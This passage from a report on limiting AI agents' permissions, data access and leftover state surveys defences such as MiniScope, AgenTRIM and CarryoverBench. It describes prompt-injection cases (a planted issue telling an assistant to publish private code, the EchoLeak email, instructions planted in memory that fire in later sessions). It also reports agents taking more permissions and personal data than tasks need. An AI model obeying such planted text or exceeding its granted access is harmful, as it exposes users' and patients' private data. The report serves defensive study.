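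The solver can also be used to measure how well language models choose permissions. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the planned operations and the list of scopes, and asked for the least privilege those operations needed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. When the first three erred, they usually granted too much. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but the solver is also fast, adding only 1–6% to the time a request took.

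Companies make the same mistake in their products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested scopes that allow 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

MiniScope can limit permissions only as finely as the scopes a service offers. GitHub was not among the ten services studied, but if its only suitable scope were the broad "repo" permission, the solver would have to select it, and the assistant would again have 40 tools. A scope for reading issues would remove the write tools but might still cover every repository. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem with Slack, where permission to send a message normally covers everyone in the workspace. They suggest also checking arguments, as Progent does, but left this out of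 the basic design to avoid burdening users with detailed approvals.

When the build fix arrives, the solver keeps the scopes already granted and looks for the smallest addition. The user can allow the addition once, for the session or always, but "always" creates a standing permission again.

The study used synthetic requests and measured permissions, delay and the number of confirmations. It doesn't report attack success or task completion, so its results can't be compared with Progent's.

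A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two sets can both suffice although neither contains the other, and that MiniScope's designers do not discuss this. For instance, the assistant could summarise one repository's issues with permission to read everything in that repository, or with permission to read only issues but in every repository. Which permission is narrower depends on whether the owner worries more about the code in that repository or the issues in the others, and counting operations can't determine this.

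### AgenTRIM: different tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use as the work proceeds. Before the agent is deployed, AgenTRIM runs it to confirm which tools exist and what they actually do. It then labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk, although the owner can define these categories differently.

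While the agent works, AgenTRIM looks at the calls it proposes at each step:

- If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk tool is available.
- If all of them are high-risk, only the tools in the proposal are available, and a second language model judges each call.
- If the proposal is mixed, only the low-risk tools are available, and the agent has to propose the rest again later.

For the issue summary, this would leave about 24 reading tools available in every repository, when the task needs only two. But switching to the build fix would be easy. The tool for writing code becomes available when the assistant proposes to use it and is removed at the next step, so nobody has to issue a new token.

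The filter lets through any high-risk tool that the agent proposes on its own, so the judge has to stop a planted instruction that leads to a write. The judge receives only a short summary of the task's progress, which keeps it separate from the agent's reasoning. But another model writes that summary partly from tool outputs, so planted text might still reach the judge, and this protection is weaker than a fixed rule on arguments.

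On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than the four defences that come with the benchmark, and the agent completed more ordinary tasks than it did with no defence. The extra completions probably come from breaking the work into tracked steps, because completion dropped markedly when the researchers removed the progress summary. Against leading rival defences, including Progent, AgenTRIM also kept successful attacks low, and its agent completed more tasks than any rival's. Betser and colleagues took the rivals' results from their own papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of that lead. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

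### Predicting permissions from the task description

Another approach is to predict, before work begins, every permission the task will need. This was impractical for employees, but an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a label listing which of 15 permissions it required, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan's system grants a permission only if three layers agree:

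- a fixed limit for the department, similar to a conventional role
- a classifier, a small language model trained to predict the required permissions from the task's wording
- rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and sending requests to outside servers.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, he gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. Four permissions had weight 3, eight had weight 2 and three had weight 1, so an agent holding all 15 had an exposure of 31. The table shows how much of that exposure each arrangement removed, and how often each denied a task a permission it needed.

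| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier. Role limits on their own removed little because a department's limit has to cover everything its staff might do. Adding role limits to the classifier gained only 0.2 points, and did so by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

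The measure of exposure is generous because it also gives credit for removing permissions that the system should have kept, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. The starting point, in which every agent has every permission, is also harsher than at most companies. Still, the classifier was fairly precise. It left each task with an average exposure of about 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was more than the task needed.

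Before running the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied something they needed, and precision, the share of grants that are correct, had to average at least 0.90 across the permissions. The recommended settings reached a precision of 0.915 but denied 21 of the 100 tasks something they needed. The sample is small, but that many denials make a true rate below 10% unlikely. No other setting met both requirements.

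Lowering the classifier's thresholds doesn't solve the problem. At the loosest settings, it still denied needed permissions in 16% of tasks, and it granted unneeded ones in 41%. Noyan also compared the trained classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model working from six examples. At the settings used for that comparison, Haiku denied needed permissions in fewer tasks (11% against 21%) but granted unneeded ones in more (42% against 23%). Noyan improved precision and reduced denials by replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

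He attributes much of the remaining over-granting to permissions that are too coarse. His list has a single permission for reading a database, whether it holds product names or salaries, and that permission made up a quarter of all excess grants. In the GitHub example, a list this coarse could give the issue summary permission to read and the build fix permission to write, but it couldn't confine either to one repository.

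The rules against combining certain permissions had no effect while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker getting around it. The rules reduced exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments and did not reduce it in the other three. In the affected departments, they also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Nearly all of those tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, but the department's limit contained both, so the rule removed one in advance. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but did not test this.

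The AuthBench benchmark tests the permission sets that general-purpose models write for themselves, before a task runs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises the results, which show that frontier models can withhold access that a task needs while granting access that it doesn't. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes the same pattern and adds that models are not simply too cautious or too permissive. If so, making a model stricter will remove some of the excess access but break more tasks, much as Noyan's thresholds did.

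### When the task description is ambiguous or poisoned

Noyan's tasks were all legitimate and had agreed answers. Real requests are often less clear. "Fix the failing build" might or might not allow the assistant to delete a failing test, change the pipeline or push the fix straight to the live version of the code. Two developers on the same team could disagree about which of these it allows.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent has a mode in which its checker, based on a language model, approves some actions without asking the user. Given the original requests, the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Neither stronger models nor more context consistently helped.

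The reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools returned, so a checker could hardly have inferred them by reading more carefully. When the researchers wrote the rules out and ran the complete tasks again, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

This is good evidence for writing limits down, but written limits help only with problems the writer foresees. The git rule at PocketOS, for example, didn't cover the deletion that happened. A rule like "change only files in this repository, and never the pipeline" covers many actions at once, and the owner can also restrict the token to match it.

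Another option is to treat anything unclear as not authorised. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which works out the permitted values from the request, such as the account and amount for a bank transfer. If a call goes beyond those values, PAuth opens a permission dialogue. Its benchmark includes vague requests and more precise versions of them, and PAuth is meant to stop calls based on the vague ones and allow calls based on the precise ones. For the GitHub summary, "my main project" would lead to a question, while the repository's full name would not. This approach reduces wrong guesses but adds approval prompts.

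Poisoned descriptions are harder to deal with. Noyan acknowledges that his classifier will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task's wording. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign. That is reasonable for the issue summary, because the developer types one sentence and the dangerous text is in the issues. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent called CapScope that predicts a ceiling on permissions from the task before the model has seen any repository text or tool output. An instruction hidden in an issue therefore comes too late to raise the ceiling. Any other agents that CapScope starts for parts of the work can only receive permissions within it.

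The order helps less when outsiders supply the task. If a company lets the assistant start work on each new issue automatically, for example, the issue is the task description. A stranger could write that the build fails because of a missing password and ask the assistant to copy it from another repository. A system that predicts permissions from this text may work exactly as designed and still grant access to the password. People also paste emails and web pages into their requests, so Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt.

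In such cases, a safe limit must come from something the attacker can't write, such as the owner's settings. Noyan's role limits meet this condition, but they removed only 27.9% of the exposure.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose combining fixed limits of this sort with permissions that can expand and contract while the agent works, an approach they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions it always holds. The owner sets an envelope, the most the agent may obtain without a policy change. The organisation adds a ceiling, a list of operations and combinations that the agent must never have.

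The agent can borrow permissions that lie between the baseline and the envelope. A separate program, the issuer, grants each one for a limited time and deducts from a slowly refilling budget for every minute the agent holds it. Permissions return to the baseline when the time runs out, when the agent gives them back early or when the budget reaches zero. The agent sees the deduction rates in advance, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget.

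The proposal sets a higher price for permissions that allow greater changes. In its example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The issuer multiplies the total by 1/(1 − proximity), where proximity measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Repeated requests raise the price further.

The main forbidden combination comes from the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline under which an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Proximity is the share of the three that the session already has:

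- With one property, proximity is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.
- With two properties, proximity is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3.
- With all three, the formula would divide by zero. The issuer refuses the request, whatever the budget.

The properties stay with the session even after the agent gives the permission back, because the model still has the text it read.

In the GitHub example, the developer has a public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the assistant read issues in the two public repositories, so the summary uses no units. But strangers can write those issues, which gives the session its first property, untrusted input. For the build fix, reading the public repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds the second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units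 a minute.

An agent that responds to these prices would use read access for six minutes to find the fault, then request write access, push the repair six minutes later and return both permissions. This would cost 93 units out of a budget of 600, including a small surcharge for the second request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240.

The proposal also traces a prompt injection through the same system. An issue instructs the assistant to collect the developer's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository a minute, and the price rises with each request. When it tries to publish the code, the issuer refuses because that would add the third property. The assistant has access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out, and the owner receives one request covering 22 more. The ceiling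 prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the assistant can read.

The issuer doesn't read the task description, so misleading wording can't directly raise the limits, but the limits also fit the task less closely. The envelope in the example covers all 50 repositories, and the injected assistant obtained eight that had nothing to do with summarising issues. Progent's two rules would have denied all eight. The ceiling would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project after reading public issues, unless the owner approved an exception or arranged a safe hand-over to another session.

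This proposal has not been tested experimentally. Its figures come from a short simulation that involved no language model and used settings chosen to make the behaviour visible. The nearest evidence is the later test in which Parkinson and colleagues added privilege labels to tool descriptions. That test had no budget, expiring permissions or enforcement, and the labels alone often only delayed the use of powerful tools. Agents may therefore pay less attention to prices than the example assumes.

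The ceiling and the budget would still limit the agent if its model ignored the prices, as long as the issuer controls every credential the agent can reach and someone has labelled the three properties correctly. The issuer would not control a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS.

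## How much data should an agent be allowed to load?

An agent that holds only the permissions its task needs can still load far too much data. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's agent for a patient's fasting glucose reading from this morning. The agent needs permission to query patient records, and that may be its only permission. But it can request either the glucose field alone or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. A credential limited to the task may allow both queries, because both read the same record.

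Extra data is a risk even if the agent leaves it out of its answer, because whatever a tool returns normally stays in the agent's context, its running list of messages, for the rest of the session. A later question, a planted instruction or a mistake can then lead the agent to reveal it. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a common route, in which an agent reads a file with one permitted tool and passes some of the contents to another, such as email. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), a small test of three models on 20 tasks, 81–88% of tool calls under the default prompt passed on at least one piece of personal data that the call didn't need.

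### The minimum data for a task

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as part of a task's minimum data only if removing it prevents the agent from completing the task correctly. Information that only confirms the answer or adds context does not count. For the nurse's request, the minimum is one number from one patient's record.

If the same reading appears in two files, the agent can do without either one, so a strict item-by-item test would exclude both. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore allow several minimum sets for the same task. The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A hospital with two patients of the same name might treat the date of birth as necessary, since a reading from the wrong patient is a wrong answer. For real workplaces, the researchers recommend that the workflow's owner set the minimum with a privacy reviewer or an expert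 in the field, and that the agent take no part in the decision.

### What agents load when nobody attacks them

PrivacyPeek is a benchmark of 1,182 simulated cases from 16 areas of work, such as healthcare, finance and education. Each case contains an ordinary request, with no attacker and no planted text, and the agent can always complete it without leaving the minimum. The researchers looked for seven kinds of excess:

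- opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name, such as a staff roster
- opening an unrelated file whose name suggests secrets, such as a list of passwords
- opening a second version of the requested file in another format, which contains more detail
- loading records from outside the requested period
- requesting every field when a few would do
- opening an unneeded file marked as confidential
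- loading details that support a sensitive inference, such as purchases that suggest a pregnancy.

All ten models loaded out-of-scope data, from 6.77% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, which resembles the nurse's request, Claude Sonnet 4 had to report a patient's glucose and HbA1c, a longer-term measure of blood sugar. It could have requested only those two fields, but it used an asterisk to request every field. Its answer contained only the two lab values, so a check of the answer would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers then switched off its tools and asked a follow-up question, the model disclosed the patient's national identity number.

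In 45.60% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 both loaded out-of-scope data and disclosed a protected fact when asked follow-up questions. These questions were directly about the protected facts, so the results show what someone could extract from the context, not how often it would come out in normal use.

### Does greater capability cause the excess?

Models that completed more tasks also tended to load more out-of-scope data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.818, where 1 would mean that both measures put the ten models in the same order. The correlation is about 0.85 when calculated on completed tasks alone, so the pattern isn't explained by weak models failing before they load much data.

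Greater capability may not cause the excess loading. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed similar shares of tasks (85.70% and 86.46%), but GPT-5.1 loaded out-of-scope data in 20.56% of cases, well under half of Claude Sonnet 4's rate. GPT-5.1 also completed more tasks than the older GPT-4.1 while loading less. Ten models from four companies is a small sample, and the models differ in training as well as ability. Every task could be completed with the minimum data, so the extra data was never necessary.

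All ten models are also old by now. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but they counted unnecessary tool calls rather than unnecessary fields. The seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the request literally required. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio but also missed the most tools it needed, which fits the earlier pattern.

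The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. Zhang, Wan and colleagues wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all of which needed the same tools. Precise requests led to almost no excess calls, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary.

They attribute this to omissions being treated as worse than unnecessary calls. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a certain tool, c⁻ the loss from leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the loss from calling an unneeded one. The expected loss is θc⁻ if the model leaves the tool out and (1 − θ)c⁺ if it calls it, so calling has the lower expected loss whenever θ is above c⁺/(c⁻ + c⁺). If an omission counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, that threshold is 1/(9 + 1), so the model should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many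 tools pass that threshold. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not look inside the models. If it is right, the excess comes from what training rewards, and more capable models could load less if their training also penalised unnecessary access.

### Instructions and labels

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave five models an instruction to act as a privacy-aware assistant, with a list of protected categories such as health and financial records.

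| Model | Tasks completed, no instruction | Out-of-scope data loaded, no instruction | Out-of-scope data loaded, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |

More than half of the excess remained on every model. This may be partly because the instruction told the agent never to "expose" sensitive data, which applies more to its answers than to its queries. An instruction to request the fewest possible fields might work better. Confidentiality labels inside the data did not reliably prevent disclosure either, although only 44 cases had them.

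Instructions seem to work better at limiting what an agent discloses. In *AGENTDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 246 tasks, such as writing a forum post based on a private chat, and checked whether the agents typed irrelevant private facts. A privacy instruction with worked examples cut GPT-4o's leaks from 35.4% to 8.1% of tasks, while task success fell from 43.5% to 39.8%. But the private chat was in the agent's context from the start, so the instruction reduced leaks without reducing the data a later attack could reach.

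Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models judge privacy better when asked about it than when acting, but the evidence is mixed. The end-to-end privacy scores in their comparison are identical to the task-success scores in their main results, which looks like an error. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o-mini still did much worse when acting, but the two Llama models did slightly better.

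### Narrower sources, fields and dates

A hospital can also use a source allowlist, which names the files or tables a task may use and hides the rest. For the nurse's request, the list would contain only this patient's record, so the agent could not open the staff roster, a password file or another patient's notes.

Field selection limits the data an agent receives from a permitted source. In the PrivacyPeek case, the narrow query returned only two lab values. The hospital could remove the asterisk option from the tool, or use a rule on the tool's arguments, as Progent does, to block any query that requests more than the glucose field.

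A time window does the same for dates. In another PrivacyPeek example, an agent had to report a patient's vital signs for that day but loaded the full history, which included a past episode of dangerously low blood sugar. Having the tool select the data helps, because an agent that has to find the latest reading itself needs to see all of them, whereas a tool that accepts "latest" as an argument can return just one.

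With all three limits, the nurse's agent receives a single number. Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend such controls but tested only instructions. The limits would stop a tool from returning addresses, but it is unclear how often they would also withhold something the task needs. When Noyan's classifier chose permissions, it withheld something needed in about a fifth of tasks.

The limits also have to be tight. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a list of exactly the tools each request needed, the agents stopped making extra calls and task completion did not fall. When they added spare tools to the list, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number of spare tools.

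### Access rights and the EchoLeak flaw

Many companies let an agent search all their documents, and some run that search under a powerful service account. A receptionist could then get an answer drawn from psychiatric notes. The search can prevent this by applying the access rights of the person asking. This limit is necessary but wide, because a nurse may be able to open thousands of records even though each question concerns only a few.

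*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email that had the same read access as its user. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that one email from outside an organisation, containing disguised instructions, could make Copilot leak internal data. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it retrieved the email along with internal material, and its answer caused confidential details to be sent to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

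The injection caused the leak, but broad retrieval determined how much data could leak. If Copilot had been able to search only a project's folder when answering a question about that project, the attacker could have obtained only what was in that folder. Copilot probably wouldn't have loaded the email either, since it was in the mailbox. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from accessing outside messages in some settings. The drawback is that employees sometimes need to ask about a customer's email.

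### Redaction and separate filters

Some tools can only return a whole page or record, but a program can redact the output before the agent sees it. Simple redaction looks for fixed types of data, such as identity and card numbers. It takes little computing power, but it doesn't adjust to the task, so it would mask a phone number the agent has been asked to call. It could also miss a sentence about depression in a doctor's notes.

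*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models to filter data according to the task. The first reads the user's data and the task, then selects the fields the task needs. The second talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking, and sees only those fields. Because the first model never reads the outside party's messages, those messages can't make it release more data. In the tests, the outside party invented reasons to share private data, including an alien invasion.

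*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar filter in a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and the filter passes selected parts of it to an agent that exists only for one task. Other components check the messages going in and out.

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters what is on the user's screen before it goes to a remote model. A small model on the user's device scores each element from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. The filter removes elements that score below 1 for necessity. Of the rest, it replaces the contents of those that score 5 or more for sensitivity with a placeholder and leaves the others unchanged.

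The table shows the measured effects, including that of a simple filter from the AGENTDAM study, which used GPT-4o to clean the data before the agent started. The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Filter | Exposure without → with filter | Usefulness without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent, Gemini Ultra, under attack | 54.8% → 3.3% of private fields revealed | 98.2% → 87.3% of appropriate fields shared |
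| AgentSandbox, GPT-4o | 44.4% → 4.3% of attacks succeeded | 83.8% → 82.0% of tasks completed when not attacked |
| MINIM | 100% → 10.1% of irrelevant sensitive content exposed | 100% → 94.9% of needed elements preserved |
| AGENTDAM pre-filter, GPT-4o | 35.4% → 15.9% of tasks leaked | 43.5% → 39.0% of tasks completed |

AirGapAgent's result is good evidence for keeping the filter away from outside text, though the models tested date from early 2024. AirGapAgent also reduced how much appropriate data the models shared, by about 11 points for Gemini Ultra under attack and by less than a point for GPT-4 without an attack. AgentSandbox's figures cover the whole design, so they don't measure how much the data filter contributed.

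MINIM's usefulness figure is harder to interpret because it counts preserved elements rather than finished tasks, and an element with a placeholder counts as preserved. That is reasonable for a password box, where the agent may only need to know that the box exists. But the nurse's glucose reading is necessary and sensitive, so MINIM's rule could replace the number with a placeholder, leaving the agent with nothing to report.

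A general model prompted to act as a filter works less well than MINIM, though MINIM had the advantage of training on examples from the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues tried seven general models, which left between 19.4% and 31.2% of the irrelevant sensitive content exposed. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, did worst. In the AGENTDAM study, the GPT-4o filter reduced leaks less than the privacy instruction did. The case for a separate filter is therefore strongest when an attacker may be present, because an attacker can try to persuade an agent to ignore its instruction but can't retrieve data the agent never received.

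### When nobody can name the data in advance

To set any of these limits, someone has to know what the task needs. Suppose the nurse next asks why the patient's glucose has risen over the past month. The cause might be a new medicine, an infection or a change in diet, and the agent can't tell which records matter until it has seen some of them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to grant minimal access without burdening the user when the data needs are unknown at the start.

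Filters get worse when the task is vague. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave AirGapAgent only the general area of a task, such as "recommend", without saying that the user wanted a film for tonight, the share of private data it protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Users may also want some of the extra data. In the OverAct study, people who judged unnecessary tool calls wanted none of the calls that followed precise requests. When the requests were vague, they wanted 15.6% of the calls but still rejected 63.9%.

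The usual answer is to load data in stages. The agent can begin with a list of what data exists, without the contents. PrivacyPeek's simulated hospital has a tool for this, which returns the names of a record's fields but not their values. The agent could then load a month of glucose readings and the medication list, and request the doctor's notes only if those don't explain the rise. It would never need to load the home address. AirGapAgent's design includes a similar step, in which the user decides whether to release a field that the filter held back.

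Someone or something other than the agent should approve each stage. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked agents to justify their planned tool calls, the agents' unnecessary access to personal data rose by 9%, apparently because they treated a stated reason as permission. Requiring the agents to remove unjustified calls reduced that access by 36%, but they also missed slightly more of the tools they needed.

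Staged loading takes longer, and a nurse who has to approve five requests before getting an answer may stop reading them. None of these studies measured how many approvals an investigation would take or how often it would miss the cause. Staged loading would help little with some work, such as searching for unexpected patterns across thousands of records. The hospital could instead remove names and addresses before the agent loads the records and give it no way to send anything outside.

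## What must be deleted when a task ends, and who should delete it?

Once the hospital's agent has given the nurse the patient's glucose reading, the task is over, but copies of the reading usually remain. The runtime has probably written it to a transcript on disk, and the model provider has received it in a prompt. The agent may also have saved it to a temporary file or to its memory. The credential the agent used may still work. Whatever outlives a session is called persistent state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to persistent state and found more research on storing and retrieving it than on governing, undoing or deleting it.

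### What a session leaves behind

Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, lists what four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI) leave on a computer, including login tokens, settings, transcripts, indexes of past sessions and databases of chats. Some leftovers are harder to notice. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) points out that tools registered under a name stay available and event subscriptions keep firing until something removes or cancels them.

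| What remains | Where it sits | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The runtime's memory, with a copy sent to the model provider at each step | The runtime; the provider for its own copy |
| Temporary files and cached tool results | The disk of the machine or sandbox | The runtime |
| Prompt cache | The model provider's servers | The provider |
| Transcripts and logs | The user's disk, company log servers, the provider's servers | Whoever runs each of them |
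| Memory files | The agent's workspace | The runtime or the owner, and the agent if it can write there |
| Scheduled tasks and registered tools | The workspace or the runtime's scheduler | The runtime or the owner, and often the agent |
| Valid credentials | Settings files, transcripts, and anywhere else someone copied them | The service that issued them, by revoking them |

No single party can erase all of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine in plain text for 30 days by default. Anthropic also keeps data on its servers, for 30 days as standard for business customers and for five years for consumers who allow their data to be used to improve models. Some business customers can arrange for no retention. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company may keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up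 to two years, and its Claude Fable 5.2 model requires retention by default. A hospital therefore has to settle what the provider will keep before the first session, through its contract and choice of model.

Somebody can read a secret left over from a task, and a later session can act on a leftover instruction. Deleting old transcripts helps with secrets but may not remove the instructions. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic cleanup removes old session data but leaves the agent's memory files in place.

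### Secrets in transcripts and settings

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the transcripts of 45 real sessions in which one developer used the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code. They found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 sessions, though some of these may be false alarms. The 208 high-confidence matches came from five different tokens and appeared in 11 sessions.

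The developer had typed only 44 of the 1,326 records. The others were the agent's own messages (654) and the arguments it passed to tools (628), so the agent made most of the copies by repeating secrets as it worked. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, found credentials that users had pasted into their prompts in 1,059 of 230,935 session logs from a security-testing agent, or 0.46%. That count covers only prompts, so it leaves out the agent's messages and tool arguments, where Khan and K S found most of their matches.

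A secret can also enter a transcript without anyone mentioning it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent that, while debugging, listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained a key for a cloud service, so the key became part of the transcript along with the listing.

Secrets also build up in settings files. When a developer tells Claude Code to always allow a command, Claude Code saves the command, including any key in it, in a hidden file. The security company Lakera found that developers were accidentally publishing these files with their projects, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that every user and program on a Mac could read the file where the Claude Desktop app kept its tools' keys.

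A copied secret is dangerous only while it works, but many work for a long time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were still valid. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites older research that also found many secrets in public code still worked long after their owners uploaded them. Deleting a file doesn't remove the copies others have made, so the service that issued a credential has to revoke it.

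### Prompt caches shared between customers

Agents repeatedly send nearly the same long prompt. To save computing power, many model providers store the intermediate results of processing a prompt's opening in a cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which usually makes the response faster. If several customers share a cache, one can guess the opening of another's prompt, send it, and learn from the response time whether somebody recently sent the same text.

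*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. Eight of them cached prompts, and seven of those eight shared the cache among all their customers. At least five made changes after the researchers contacted them.

An intermediary between customers and providers can undo this separation. In late 2025, Fahey (2026, *CacheProbe*) filled the cache from one account and probed it from another, and found no sharing when both accounts connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. He then connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many providers under its own credentials, so each provider sees them all as one customer.

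Through the gateway, Groq reported serving one user's prompts from another user's cache in every case where it gave a count. On Fireworks, the response times were strong evidence of sharing. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of the probes hit the other user's entry, far below Fahey's 50% threshold, although random prompts should produce no such hits if the caches are fully separate. The sharing disappeared when each user supplied their own provider key.

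Fahey's probes repeated the first 95% of a random text he already knew. They showed that the caches were shared, but he did not reconstruct a stranger's prompt, which would take many guesses. The risk is probably greatest for prompts that follow a known template with only a name or number missing. The user can't delete the cached copy and can only choose an arrangement that keeps it separate.

### Instructions that outlive the attacker

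Many agents have a memory file, which the runtime adds to the prompt at the start of every session, and a list of scheduled tasks, which the runtime prompts them to carry out. If an agent copies an attacker's instruction from an email into either one, later sessions will receive it as part of the agent's own notes, even if the attacker never contacts the agent again.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *After the Attacker Leaves* using CarryoverBench, a benchmark of 101 attack tasks across 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as banking and email. Thirty-five tasks tested ordinary prompt injection within one session. In the other 66, an outsider planted text once in something the agent would read. The researchers checked whether the agent saved the text, then ran five fresh sessions to see whether it took the harmful action, such as sending private data to an outside address.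 The main tests used Nanobot, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined.

The table counts the attacks that succeeded at each stage, out of 30 through scheduled tasks and 36 through memory.

| Model | Scheduled task planted | Fired in 1st → 5th later session | Memory entry planted | Fired in 1st → 5th later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 → 3 | 8 | 6 → 6 |
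| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 → 10 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 → 15 | 17 | 11 → 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 → 21 | 24 | 16 → 15 |

The counts changed little between the first and fifth later sessions. The largest drops were two attacks out of 30, and Gemini's count for memory rose by two out of 36. This is unsurprising because the files stay the same between sessions and each run starts from nearly the same input. The only scheduled attack that took hold on GPT-5.4 failed to run in the fourth session but ran again in the fifth, so one session without an attack is weak evidence that an agent's files are clean. Nanobot's scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, so a single planted task could run up to 48 times a day.

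The models differed most in how often they saved the planted instruction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved it, but when they did, they always acted on it in at least one later session. GLM-5 acted on only 44% of the planted instructions it had saved, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an address that looked external. All five models predate autumn 2026, and newer ones may save fewer planted instructions.

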